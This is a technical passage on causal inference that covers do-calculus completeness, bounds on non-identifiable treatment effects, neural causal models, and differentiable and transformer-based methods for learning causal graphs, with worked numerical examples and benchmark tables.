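The result, known as the front-door formula, contains neither the gene nor any do(...):

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Pearl published the rules in 1995 and conjectured that they were sufficient. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved the conjecture in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), first presented in 2006, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl also proved it in 2006. If an effect is identifiable from the graph and the full observational distribution, some sequence of these rules and ordinary probability removes every do(...) from it, so if no sequence does, the effect is not identifiable. Pearl notes that polynomial-time algorithms construct the formula, so nobody has to try sequences at random.

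Completeness depends on which data are available. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give a counterexample for investigators who have only parts of the distribution. A hidden variable causes both X and Z, X causes W, and Z causes T. The investigator has separate tables for the pairs (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W) and wants the joint distribution of W and T. In the family of models that the proof uses, a single correlation describes each pair. The three tables have correlations c, cb and ca, and the correlation between W and T is

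cab = (ca)(cb) / c

If c is 0, the formula gives 0/0, even though W and T are then independent. The do-calculus combines probabilities only by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no single expression built this way is valid for every model. The answer is still unique, and one can find it by solving a set of linear equations.

### What observations leave open

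Much less can be inferred from data without a graph. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that the SCMs whose observational distribution determines all their interventional distributions form a set of measure zero, so the probability of drawing one at random is zero. For almost every SCM, observational data therefore leave at least one effect undetermined, though not necessarily all.

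The treatment example shows how much can stay open even with a graph. Suppose nobody recorded hypertension. The graph then has an arrow from treatment to survival and a hidden confounder of the two, and the records contain only four shares of the population:

| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.215 | 0.075 |
| Untreated | 0.227 | 0.483 |

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) depends on what the drug would have done for the 71 per cent who never took it. In one model they would all die if treated, and in another they would all survive. Both models have the right graph and reproduce all four shares, so the effect of treating everyone could be anything from 0.215 to 0.215 + 0.710 = 0.925.

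By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) lies between 0.227 and 0.517. The average effect of the drug therefore lies between 0.215 − 0.517 = −0.302 and 0.925 − 0.227 = 0.698, and its true value is −0.15. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome with this graph, the range for the average effect is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so we can never tell from such records whether a drug does more good than harm.

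More records would only make the estimates of the same four shares more precise. The single guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the range, 0.57, which could be wrong by up to 0.355. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a similar limit for methods that use only observational data. They measure error as the share of interventions whose results a model predicts wrongly. However large the sample, the worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind, but when the experimenters edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers differed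 from the labels based on shape in 26 per cent of cases.

### Neural causal models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to solve the identification problem. Its neural causal model, or NCM, is an SCM with two restrictions. Every exogenous variable is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every mechanism is a feedforward network that computes a variable from its parents and its exogenous inputs. Training changes only the networks' parameters.

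The restrictions do not reduce expressiveness. Xia and colleagues prove that for any SCM whose variables have finitely many values, some NCM has exactly the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. This works because a function can turn a uniform random number into a draw from any distribution, and a large enough network can represent that function. In the treatment example, a network could label a patient resistant whenever u is below 0.25, and use where u falls within that interval to determine whether the patient has hypertension.

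A model able to represent the truth may not learn it from observational data, however much there is. A corollary extends the hierarchy theorem to NCMs by showing that, for almost every SCM, some NCM matches its observational distribution but not its interventional ones. Expressiveness is part of the problem, because a class of models rich enough to contain the true drug model also contains one in which the drug would have killed every untreated patient and another in which it would have saved them all. Training on the four shares could produce any of these models.

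The remedy is to fix the wiring from the causal graph before training starts. Each network receives only the parents of its variable. For each largest group of variables in which a hidden confounder links every pair, one uniform number goes to all the networks in the group. With hypertension recorded, for example, the treatment model has three networks:

- Hypertension depends on u₁.
- Treatment depends on hypertension and u₂.
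- Survival depends on treatment and u₁.

The shared u₁ stands for resistance. If hypertension is hidden, only the networks for treatment and survival remain, and they share one number.

Any NCM wired this way satisfies every constraint that the graph places on interventional distributions. And for any SCM with that graph, some NCM wired this way has the same interventional distributions. From these two results, Xia and colleagues derive their main theorem, that an effect is identifiable from the graph exactly when all the NCMs that are wired this way and fit the data give the same effect.

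One half of the theorem is immediate because NCMs are SCMs. If all SCMs that fit the data give the same effect, so do all NCMs that fit. For the other half, suppose two SCMs fit the data but give different effects. Each has an NCM that reproduces it, so there are also two NCMs that fit and give different effects. This step requires networks expressive enough to reproduce both SCMs. Otherwise, all NCMs that fit might give the same effect even though the data don't determine it.

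When an effect is identifiable, any NCM with the correct causal graph that fits the data gives the right answer once a programmer replaces the network for X with the constant x, even though its functions and noise may differ greatly from the real ones. Without hidden confounders, every effect is identifiable, so generative networks that assume there are none can skip the identifiability test.

### One model pushed up, another pushed down

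To decide whether an effect is identifiable, Xia and colleagues train two neural causal models (NCMs) with the same causal graph on the same data. Both models must fit the data, but one maximizes the effect while the other minimizes it. If both end with the same effect, it is identifiable and the shared value is the estimate. Otherwise, the algorithm reports failure.

For yes-or-no variables, each network outputs the probability of a 1. The program draws m sets of shared noise and computes the probability of a case v as

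P(v | do(x)) ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ, uⱼ), over every Vᵢ except X

This is the truncated factorisation averaged over the hidden confounders. The program sums over the discrete possibilities instead of sampling them, so backpropagation works without a Gumbel-softmax or straight-through estimator.

The two losses combine the fit to n recorded cases with the size of the effect:

L_max = −(1/n) Σₖ log P(vₖ) − λ log P(y | do(x))

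L_min = −(1/n) Σₖ log P(vₖ) − λ log(1 − P(y | do(x)))

The weight λ starts high and falls during training. A constant high weight would distort the answer, because a model could then reach a lower loss by fitting the data badly. The treatment example with hypertension hidden can be solved by hand to show this. In the maximising model, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1 minus the model's probability that a patient is treated and dies. This probability is 0.075 in the data, but minimising L_max lowers it to 0.075 / (1 + λ). At λ = 1 the maximum is 0.963, which is above the true limit of 0.925. At λ = 0.001 it is 0.9251. The minimum is 0.215 / (1 + λ), which rises from 0.108 to 0.2148 as λ falls from 1 to 0.001.

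Xia and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from eight SCMs, each with a different graph. The effect of X on Y is identifiable in four of the graphs (back-door, front-door, M and napkin) but not in the other four (bow, extended bow, instrumental variable and "bad M"). The napkin graph requires a more complicated formula than back-door adjustment. The bow graph is the one from the treatment example with hypertension hidden. Training lasted 3,000 passes through the data, with λ falling from 1 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale. Xia and colleagues judged an effect identifiable if the two models' average effects differed by less than a threshold of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05.

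On the four identifiable graphs, the gap between the models shrank slowly towards zero, and the test's accuracy rose gradually. On the non-identifiable graphs, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. Accuracy on these graphs was high throughout, and perfect for the bow and instrumental-variable graphs, though the bow graph is an easy case because its gap should be exactly 1 whatever the data. Stopping too early would therefore mostly make the test reject identifiable effects.

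Xia and colleagues also used the same NCMs to estimate the identifiable effects. For comparison, they trained a generative model without the causal structure and used its P(y | x) in place of P(y | do(x)). Both models fitted the observed data better as the sample grew, but the comparison model estimated the effect correctly only on the M graph, where the two quantities are equal. The NCM was about as accurate as a leading statistical method designed to estimate effects directly.

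### Does the search match the do-calculus?

Xia and colleagues conclude that, in theory, deep learning could be as powerful as the do-calculus in deciding whether an effect is identifiable. Their theorems support this, but only under conditions that may not hold in practice.

The causal graph has to be correct. Suppose the investigator does not know about hypertension or resistance and draws a single arrow from treatment to survival. Both NCMs then converge on 0.741, the survival rate among the treated, and the gap of zero seems to confirm it, although the true value is 0.25. The do-calculus gives the same wrong answer from this graph, so the error is no reason to prefer algebra. The networks have a slight advantage, because some wrong graphs cannot fit the data. If hypertension is recorded but the investigator leaves out its hidden link with survival, the graph implies that untreated patients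 survive equally often with and without hypertension. The actual rates are 0.70 and 0.31, so no setting of the networks fits the data, and the poor likelihood can alert the investigator to the mistake.

The theorems also require every combination of observed values to have a positive probability, so they do not cover the earlier case of doctors who never treat patients without hypertension. The search would still give a sensible result. One model would have all the patients without hypertension survive treatment and the other would have them all die, giving a range of 0.2375 to 1. But small samples also lack combinations that are merely rare, so the gap can be wide even when the effect is identifiable.

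A more serious difficulty is that training has to find the true maximum and minimum, which gradient descent on neural networks does not guarantee. A gap near zero may mean only that both searches got stuck. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, measured how accurately two other neural methods find the ends of the range. The average errors were between 0.04 and 0.19, and widening the networks, which should have helped, made both methods worse. An investigator can repeat the training from different starting points, but repetition cannot prove that no two models fit the data and give different effects. A large gap is stronger evidence, because it comes with two explicit models that anyone can check against the data. The do-calculus gives a proof whether or not the effect can be inferred.

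The choice of threshold matters less. If 98 per cent of patients took the drug, the range for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) on the bow graph would be only 0.02 wide, and a threshold of 0.03 would wrongly classify the effect as identifiable. But this error would do little harm, because the investigator would still know the effect to within 0.02.

The neural search also takes more computation than a symbolic algorithm, which needs only the graph, runs in polynomial time and gives a formula that is valid for every dataset. The search has to train two models for each effect and each dataset. Xia and colleagues' version also loops over every joint value of the variables at each step, which means about a million values for twenty binary variables. However, the search estimates the effect as well as deciding whether it can be inferred, while the do-calculus produces only a formula, which someone still has to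 estimate and which may have exponentially many terms.

The same effects are identifiable under the symbolic and neural approaches, but the two may differ in how easily and reliably they determine this. When the graph is known and the full observational distribution is available, the symbolic algorithm is the better test. The neural search is more useful where no complete symbolic method exists, as in Kivva and colleagues' counterexample. Correctly wired NCMs can reproduce every distribution that problem involves, so with perfect training the two models would agree on the joint distribution of W and T, which the do-calculus cannot derive.

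### Bounds when the data leave a range

When an effect is not identifiable, the largest and smallest values are still useful because they bound it. Reporting a range of −0.302 to 0.698 for the drug's effect is more honest than reporting any single number. Exact formulas for such bounds exist for some graphs. For others, general-purpose programs solve polynomial optimisation problems, which grow quickly with the number of variables.

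The method that Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026 uses the same kind of networks as an NCM but replaces the likelihood with an energy distance. This compares the model's probability for each possible case with the observed share of that case, and it is zero only if all of them match. The loss is

J = energy distance + λ × average effect

A positive λ gives the lower bound and a negative λ gives the upper bound. In theory λ should shrink to zero, but training becomes unreliable when λ is very small, so Zhu and colleagues stop short of zero and extrapolate.

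A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose moving the model's distribution a small distance d away from the data raises the effect by sd and worsens the fit by kd². If the effect is given a weight of size λ, the best compromise is d = λs/(2k). The effect then overshoots its bound by an amount proportional to λ, while the misfit grows with λ². Zhu and colleagues prove the general version, assuming the solutions change smoothly with λ. They train models at four values of λ on each side of zero, from 0.005 to 0.02 in size, fit a straight line to the effects, and take its value at λ = 0.

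Xia and colleagues' loss also shows the principle. In the treatment example, the maximum is 0.9318 at λ = 0.1 and 0.9375 at λ = 0.2. A straight line through these two points gives 0.9261 at λ = 0, which is much closer to the true limit of 0.925 than either maximum.

Zhu and colleagues compared the method with two other neural methods, BCCE and NeuralPartialID, and with Autobounds, a polynomial solver. They used ten simulated datasets for each task, all involving an instrument. The table gives the average absolute error in the upper and lower bounds on the average effect.

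| Task | Extrapolation | BCCE | NeuralPartialID | Autobounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued variables | 0.020, 0.011 | 0.135, 0.087 | 0.105, 0.159 | 0, 0 |
| Three-valued variables | 0.018, 0.010 | 0.154, 0.125 | 0.191, 0.162 | 0, 0 |
| With a proxy for the confounder | 0.032, 0.026 | 0.093, 0.107 | 0.067, 0.077 | 0.033, 0.020 (not converged) |
| With a mediator | 0.020, 0.021 | 0.056, 0.037 | 0.128, 0.099 | 0.136, 0.171 (not converged) |

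The solver is preferable where it converges. The new method is most useful on the graph with a mediator, where the solver's bounds were far too loose. In one three-valued example, the true range was −0.427 to 0.361. Extrapolation gave −0.430 to 0.363, while the trained models themselves gave about −0.450 to 0.388. The method took 330 seconds on such a dataset, compared with 84 seconds for BCCE and 399 seconds for NeuralPartialID.

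An absolute error does not show whether the bounds are slightly too wide, which only makes them cautious, or slightly too narrow, in which case they may exclude the true effect. The bounds are also calculated as if the observed shares were exact, so they leave out the added uncertainty from a small sample. The method works only for discrete variables.

If the range is too wide to act on, the investigator needs either further assumptions or an experiment. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with every candidate model that fits the data, choose an intervention for which the models predict different results, carry it out, and discard the models that were wrong. They repeat this until no intervention within a cost limit could separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the result of every intervention within that limit.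 On the coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. For the drug, a single experiment in which everyone gets it would narrow the range of 0.215–0.925 to a single value.

### Scenes with a changing number of objects

An NCM has a fixed list of variables, so it is poorly suited to domains like road traffic, where the number of cars, signals and pedestrians varies between scenes. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the approach to such domains. It first proves that identification is harder there than in the ordinary setting, because without assumptions about the causal structure, data from some scenes do not even determine the observational distribution of a new one.

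In the example, the first rule is that a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk", and the second is that it brakes if an odd number of them do. The two rules make the same predictions if no car has more than one signal. Drivers do the opposite of what the rule requires 20 per cent of the time, so when a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

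A relational neural causal model has one network for each type of attribute, such as whether a car brakes, and reuses it for every object of that type. The network's inputs are counts, such as how many pedestrians are crossing in the car's path. The max-min search works as before, except that both models must fit the scenes in the data while one maximises and the other minimises an effect in the new scene. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that this decides identifiability correctly if the relational causal graph is known, all attributes are discrete, the number of related objects is limited and no hidden confounder links different objects.

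The experiments used simulated traffic, with 10,000 samples per scene, to test how well the models estimate the probability that a car brakes if every pedestrian in its path is made to cross. Signals confound this effect because they influence both pedestrians and drivers. Where the effect was identifiable, the relational models' squared error was often about a hundredth of that of ordinary NCMs and non-causal networks, even when only those other models had been trained on the target scene. As the braking example would suggest, the relational model failed when it had been trained only on cars with at most one signal and the target car had two. Adding a second training scene fixed this.

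In a further test, the two models were trained on scenes with two cars, one behind the other, and queried about a scene with three. The gap between the models fell to almost zero for an identifiable effect of one car on another, but stayed large for an effect within a single car, which a hidden confounder makes unidentifiable.

### Estimators that are close enough

All these senses of identifiability assume that the investigator knows the distribution exactly. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) propose a definition for finite data. The investigator chooses a prior distribution over SCMs, a class of estimators, an error tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. An effect is computationally identifiable if some estimator in the class comes within ε of the true effect with probability at least 1 − δ over SCMs drawn from the prior and data drawn from those SCMs.

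Bynum and colleagues search for such an estimator by simulating thousands of SCMs, generating a dataset from each, and training a network to predict the effect from the dataset. They then measure how often its predictions fall within a chosen tolerance on new simulations. Unlike the max-min search, this method does not look for the two most extreme models, so an effect that is unidentifiable in Pearl's sense can pass. With hypertension hidden, an estimator that always answered 0.57 for the treatment data would satisfy any tolerance of 0.355 or more. A prior that makes extreme models rare would allow a much smaller tolerance, but the result would then depend on the prior as much as on the data.

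The definition helps with questions that the do-calculus doesn't address, such as how much experimental data to add to an observational study. In one simulation, a hidden confounder affected both treatment and outcome, and the investigators wanted to estimate the effect of raising everyone's treatment by one unit. Adding experimental data made the estimates much better, especially when confounding was strong. But using only experimental data was worse than using none, because the experiments drew the treatment from a different range than occurs naturally.

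A negative result is harder to interpret. When Bynum and colleagues estimated the drug-like effect of a treatment on individual units, increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 cases sometimes made the estimates substantially worse. On the same task, one network architecture explained 47 per cent of the variation in the true effects and another explained 89 per cent, so an investigator who had tried only the weaker one might have blamed the data.

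## Learning the causal graph by gradient descent

Every method so far requires the investigator to supply the causal graph, or at least the causal order. A program can instead try to learn the graph from data, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, too many to check one by one. Gradient descent works by changing numbers gradually, so the graph is usually represented as a matrix W, in which the entry wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and 0 means no arrow. The earlier chain, with x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂ and x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃, has w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = 3 and zeros elsewhere.

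Fitting W to data is not enough, because the best fit contains loops. With only x₁ and x₂ and noise of variance 1, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 5. A least-squares score adds up the variance in each variable that its supposed parents leave unexplained. The correct arrow x₁ → x₂ scores 1 + 1 = 2, which is better than the 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 for the reversed arrow. But a matrix with both arrows, which form a loop, has the lowest score of the three, 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

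### A smooth test for loops

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found an equation that holds exactly when a graph with d variables has no loops:

h(W) = tr exp(W∘W) − d = 0

Here W∘W is W with every entry squared, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and exp is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … Each diagonal entry of Aᵏ is the total weight of all routes that start at one variable and return to it in k steps. The identity matrix I contributes d to the trace, and the other terms contribute nothing unless the graph has a loop. Squaring the entries makes every route's weight nonnegative, so loops cannot cancel each other out.

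For a two-variable loop with w₁₂ = a and w₂₁ = b, the square of W∘W is a²b² times the identity matrix, and odd powers have zeros on the diagonal. The constraint becomes

h(W) = 2(a²b²/2! + a⁴b⁴/4! + …) = 2 cosh(ab) − 2

which is zero only if a or b is zero. In the looped fit above, a = 2 and b = 0.4, so h = 0.67. Its derivative is 0.71 with respect to a and 3.55 with respect to b, so gradient descent on h shrinks the weaker arrow, here the wrong one, five times as fast.

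Zheng and colleagues' method, NOTEARS, combines this constraint with a score F(W), the least-squares error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones:

F(W) + αh(W) + (ρ/2)h(W)²

The program minimises this over W, raises α by ρh(W), and repeats, with ρ large enough to make h fall substantially each time. The penalty on loops therefore grows for as long as any remain. Fewer than ten rounds were usually enough, after which the program sets all weights below a threshold to zero. The threshold matters because h flattens out near zero. Both derivatives above vanish when b reaches 0, so removing a loop completely can require a very large α or ρ.

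NOTEARS was far more accurate than a leading greedy search on simulated graphs with many arrows and up to 100 variables. The two methods tied on real measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in 7,466 human immune cells, for which biologists have a consensus graph of 20 arrows. Either method's result would need 22 arrows added, removed or reversed to match that graph, while a graph with no arrows would need only 20.

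### What interventions add

The least-squares score gave the right direction for x₁ and x₂ because their noise had equal variance. Without such an assumption, observational data determine only a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The graphs X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y form one class, since all three imply that X and Y are independent given Z.

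Setting Z in an experiment distinguishes the three graphs, because only Y responds in the first, only X in the second, and both in the third. Setting X is less informative, because no other variable responds in either the second or the third.

Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, build this reasoning into a likelihood. Their method, DCDI, gives each variable a neural network that outputs the variable's distribution. A mask of zeros and ones multiplies the network's inputs and lets through only the supposed parents, so the masks together are the graph. The data come in groups, one observational and one for each experiment. In an experiment, each targeted variable gets a new network, and all the others keep the networks that they use for the observational data:

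p⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = ∏ pⱼ(xⱼ | paⱼ) over untargeted j × ∏ pⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(xⱼ | paⱼ) over targeted j

If the experimenters fix a variable's value outright, its factor drops out, leaving the truncated factorisation. The score is the log-likelihood of all the groups minus a penalty for each arrow.

Suppose experimenters set x₂ in the two-variable example. In the observational data, x₁ averages 0.4 times x₂, but in the experimental data x₁ does not depend on x₂. A graph with the arrow x₂ → x₁ must use the same mechanism for x₁ in both datasets, and no single mechanism fits both. The correct graph, x₁ → x₂, can fit both because it predicts x₁ without using x₂.

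Brouillard and colleagues prove that a graph with the highest possible score cannot be distinguished from the true graph using the given experiments. If each variable is the sole target of some experiment, only the true graph achieves that score. The proof assumes unlimited data, sufficiently flexible networks, a small enough penalty, no loops or hidden confounders, and no effects that exactly cancel. It also assumes that training finds the maximum, which gradient descent may not do. DCDI learns a probability for each mask entry, samples masks with the straight-through Gumbel estimator, and applies the NOTEARS constraint to the matrix of probabilities.

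Sometimes nobody knows which variables an experiment changed, as when a drug acts on more genes than its makers intended. DCDI then learns a second set of masks, which record the targets of each experiment, and penalizes the number of targets. Without this penalty, the model could treat every variable as a target and fit a separate mechanism for each group, so the experiments would no longer help to separate graphs in the same equivalence class. With the penalty, and under the same assumptions, maximizing the score identifies the targets as well as the class of graphs. The investigator still has to know which group is observational.

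The main tests used simulated graphs of 10 and 20 variables, with one or four arrows per variable on average and 10,000 samples per dataset. DCDI outperformed the other methods on the denser graphs. On linear data, the best method was often GIES, a greedy search that assumes linear effects. When the targets were unknown, DCDI did better than the one other method tested, except on sparse linear graphs. On the protein data, it only matched existing methods. *SCOUT* (2026) extends the approach to graphs with feedback loops, again with unknown targets, but does not allow for hidden confounders.

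### Fitting mechanisms and graphs in turn

DCDI trains its mechanisms and masks together. Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Causal Structure Discovery from Interventions*, whose first version predates DCDI, alternate between them:

1. The program samples graphs from its current probabilities for each arrow and trains the masked networks on observational data only.
2. It samples more graphs and scores them by how well the networks predict data from an intervention, leaving out the variable that the intervention set. Arrows that appear in the better-scoring graphs become more probable.

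If a graph includes the wrong arrow x₂ → x₁, the network learns in the first phase that x₁ averages 0.4 times x₂. If someone then sets x₂ to 5, the network predicts that x₁ will average 2, but the true average is 0. Graphs with this arrow score badly, so the arrow's probability falls.

The method penalizes only two-variable loops, using a cosh term like the one above. Ke and colleagues left longer loops unpenalized because they judged that suppressing them was not worth the computation. When an experiment's target is unknown, the program guesses that it is the variable whose log-likelihood has dropped most. Early guesses can be wrong because the networks do not yet predict well, but over a whole training run, guessing worked almost as well as knowing the target. The program picks one target per experiment, whereas DCDI can learn that an experiment had several. Ke and colleagues also use a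 score-function gradient instead of DCDI's straight-through estimate.

### Graphs that depend on the units

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) cast doubt on the early successes of NOTEARS and its successors by pointing out that the least-squares score depends on the units of measurement. In the two-variable example, recording x₁ in units a tenth of the size multiplies its variance by 100 and reverses the preferred arrow. Standardising the data, so that every variable has a variance of 1, gives both directions of the arrow the same score.

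| Data | Variances of x₁ and x₂ | Score of x₁ → x₂ (correct) | Score of x₂ → x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 1 and 5 | 2 | 5.2 |
| x₁ in smaller units | 100 and 5 | 101 | 25 |
| Standardised | 1 and 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Simulated data favour the method because an effect usually has higher variance than its causes, since it inherits their variance and adds noise of its own. Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in simulations like those used to test NOTEARS, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

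They then wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On 50-variable graphs, it matched both NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar method with a likelihood score. NOTEARS did far worse on standardised data. The protein data had a varsortability of only 0.57, so success in the simulations was a poor guide to performance on that data.

Standardising does not remove every clue to the causal order. In a chain where each variable is the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbours rise in the causal direction (0.71, 0.82, 0.87), and a method could exploit this pattern too.

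Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, replied that varsortability is the wrong explanation. In their counterexample, A has variance 0.5, B is A/2 plus noise of variance 1, and C is A + B/2 plus noise of variance 0.5. Variance rises along every arrow, yet the true graph has a least-squares score of 2, while a graph with the arrow between B and C reversed has a better (lower) score of 1.92. Least squares requires roughly equal noise variances, and standardisation destroys that equality. In simulated 50-variable graphs that began with equal noise variances, standardisation made the largest about 2,000 times the smallest. The practical problem remains, since an investigator with real data rarely knows which units would make the noise variances equal.

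Ng and colleagues also found a problem that the choice of units does not explain. They tested a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise on 50-variable graphs, with a million samples and a varsortability of 0.97. It made 120 errors on average, while a graph with no arrows would have had 50. PC and FGES, two older methods that search over discrete graphs, averaged 1.6 and 0.6 errors, respectively. GOLEM did well when it started from the FGES answer, which suggests that gradient descent had been getting stuck in poor local optima.

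Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, attribute the problem to the score. A Gaussian likelihood in effect adds up the logarithms of the unexplained variances instead of the variances. In the two-variable example, the correct arrow then scores log 1 + log 1 = 0 and the reversed one log 5 + log 0.2 = 0, and they tie in any other units too. They should tie, because observations of a linear system with Gaussian noise cannot determine the direction. With a smooth penalty that approximates the number of arrows, the best-scoring graphs all belong to the true graph's equivalence class, provided no effects cancel. But this guarantee too applies only to the best possible score, which Ng and colleagues' experiments suggest gradient descent may not reach.

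The variance pattern still appears in new benchmarks. *Composable Causality* (2026) measured a varsortability of 0.93 in its own simulated time series, where sorting by variance reached an F1 score of 0.93 and a NOTEARS-style method reached 0.99. The benchmark now includes standardised data for comparison. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) notes evidence that some real data have the pattern, and suggests stating it explicitly as an assumption. That is reasonable where an investigator can defend the assumption for the dataset and its units.

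### Transformers as graph learners

Researchers have recently studied whether transformers, the networks behind large language models, can do this job. A transformer processes a sequence of items, and its attention layers let each item use information from the others. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) worked out by hand the weights of a transformer that exactly performs one update of a NOTEARS-style solver. An update takes 16 layers for up to 16 variables, and stacking copies of those layers performs further updates. The network has to carry both W and α from one update to the next, because the same W can lead to different updates when α differs.

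On simulated data and seven published network structures, replaying these updates gave the same graphs as the ordinary solver, including the wrong ones. The solver uses least squares, so its results depend on the variables' units, and so do the transformer's. Roy and Karmakar also trained attention models for the task instead of constructing them, but these models did not execute the update reliably or work on larger graphs. The construction proves that a transformer can run such an algorithm, but not that training would produce one that does.

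*DCD-PFN* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer on many simulated datasets and then applies it to new ones without further training. The transformer predicts each variable's Markov boundary, which consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. The method then removes variables and predicts again. If removing Z takes Y out of X's boundary, Y was there only because X and Y both cause Z, so the arrows from X and Y both point to Z. The output is an equivalence class of graphs, which is the most that observational data can determine without further assumptions.

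The simulated tests used 800 samples, and the noise was often stronger than the signal. The table gives the average number of errors, with an added row for a graph with no arrows.

| Method | 10 variables | 15 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCD-PFN | 6.6 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| DirectLiNGAM (assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise) | 7.6 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| GOLEM | 7.7 | 11.7 | 15.8 |
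| NOTEARS | 8.2 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| AVICI (pretrained to predict the whole graph at once) | 7.4 | 12.6 | 21.8 |
| PC | 8.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| No arrows | 9 | 14 | 19 |

DCD-PFN was the most accurate at every size, but it found only 26 to 30 per cent of the arrows. On the protein data, it found 6 of the 20 arrows and added no false ones. When all the results are converted to equivalence classes, DCD-PFN has 14 errors, GOLEM has 15 and NOTEARS has 18.

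A bolder claim is that a transformer trained only to forecast learns the causal graph as a by-product. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, consider several quantities measured over time and ask how sensitive the forecast of one is to each past value of another:

H = E[(∂ log p(xᵢ at time t | the past) / ∂xⱼ at time t − ℓ)²]

They prove that xⱼ directly causes xᵢ with delay ℓ exactly when H is above zero, under four main assumptions:

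- Hidden variables do not create a dependence between a variable and something that does not cause it.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The forecaster receives enough of the past to include every direct cause.
- No effects cancel exactly.

The result follows mostly from these assumptions. Time order fixes the direction of every arrow. Because misleading hidden causes are ruled out, any past value that still improves the forecast when all the other past values are already known must be a direct cause. As the paper acknowledges, any model that fits the conditional distribution would work, so the theorem is not specific to transformers.

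A trained network's sensitivities are also never exactly zero, so the method keeps only the k largest for each variable, and the investigator must choose k. It computes the sensitivities with layer-wise relevance propagation, which is related to the plain gradient but more stable, because attention weights in deep transformers contain little information about the graph. In simulations, the method recovered the graph better than established methods when effects were non-linear, delays were long or the dynamics changed over time. Simpler methods needed less data when the system was linear.

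Accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables grew. Suppose an unrecorded drop in air pressure lowers a barometer in one hour and brings a storm in the next. A network that forecasts storms from barometer readings will be highly sensitive to them, so the method will mistakenly draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Passing the transformer's graph to an algorithm designed for hidden variables removed many such errors in the simulations.

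## Networks trained to predict the results of interventions directly

A network can also learn the effects of interventions as an ordinary prediction task. It takes a description of the intervention as part of its input and outputs a distribution over outcomes. No part of the network has to correspond to the mechanism that the intervention replaces, so its predictions depend on its training examples, which can come from real or simulated experiments.

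### Training on real experiments

*Interventional Sum-Product Networks* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network on data collected under several interventions. The network receives the causal graph after surgery, written as a matrix of zeros and ones, and outputs the parameters of a sum-product network, the type of learned circuit whose weights don't correspond to mechanisms. Training maximizes the likelihood of each experiment's data under the circuit for that experiment's graph, with passive observation counted as an experiment that sets no variables.

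The altered graph shows which variable the experimenters set but not the value. The main experiments therefore randomise the variable over all its values, and the user conditions on X=x afterwards. This works because X no longer has any causes, so conditioning on it gives the same result as setting it. In the treatment example, the training data would include a trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. A quarter of the treated patients in that trial survive, so the circuit learns P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.25 even if nobody recorded hypertension.

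The method avoids the problem that Papantonis and Belle found, where interventions had no effect after a learned circuit was converted into a Bayesian network. Once the neural network has produced the parameters for an intervention, the circuit can still compute any marginal or conditional probability in time proportional to its size. On four systems of four to eight variables, the method's average divergence from the true interventional distributions was between 0.001 and 0.013, where 0 is a perfect match. Two neural density models had divergences of 0.015 to 0.588 and 0.079 to 0.263.

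These tests measure how well one model can store several distributions, not whether it can predict an experiment that nobody has run. The proof that the model can represent any interventional distribution assumes data from the altered system. The model also has no noise terms for individual cases, so it cannot compute counterfactuals. Because all the interventions share the same weights, training on one experiment can change the predictions for another.

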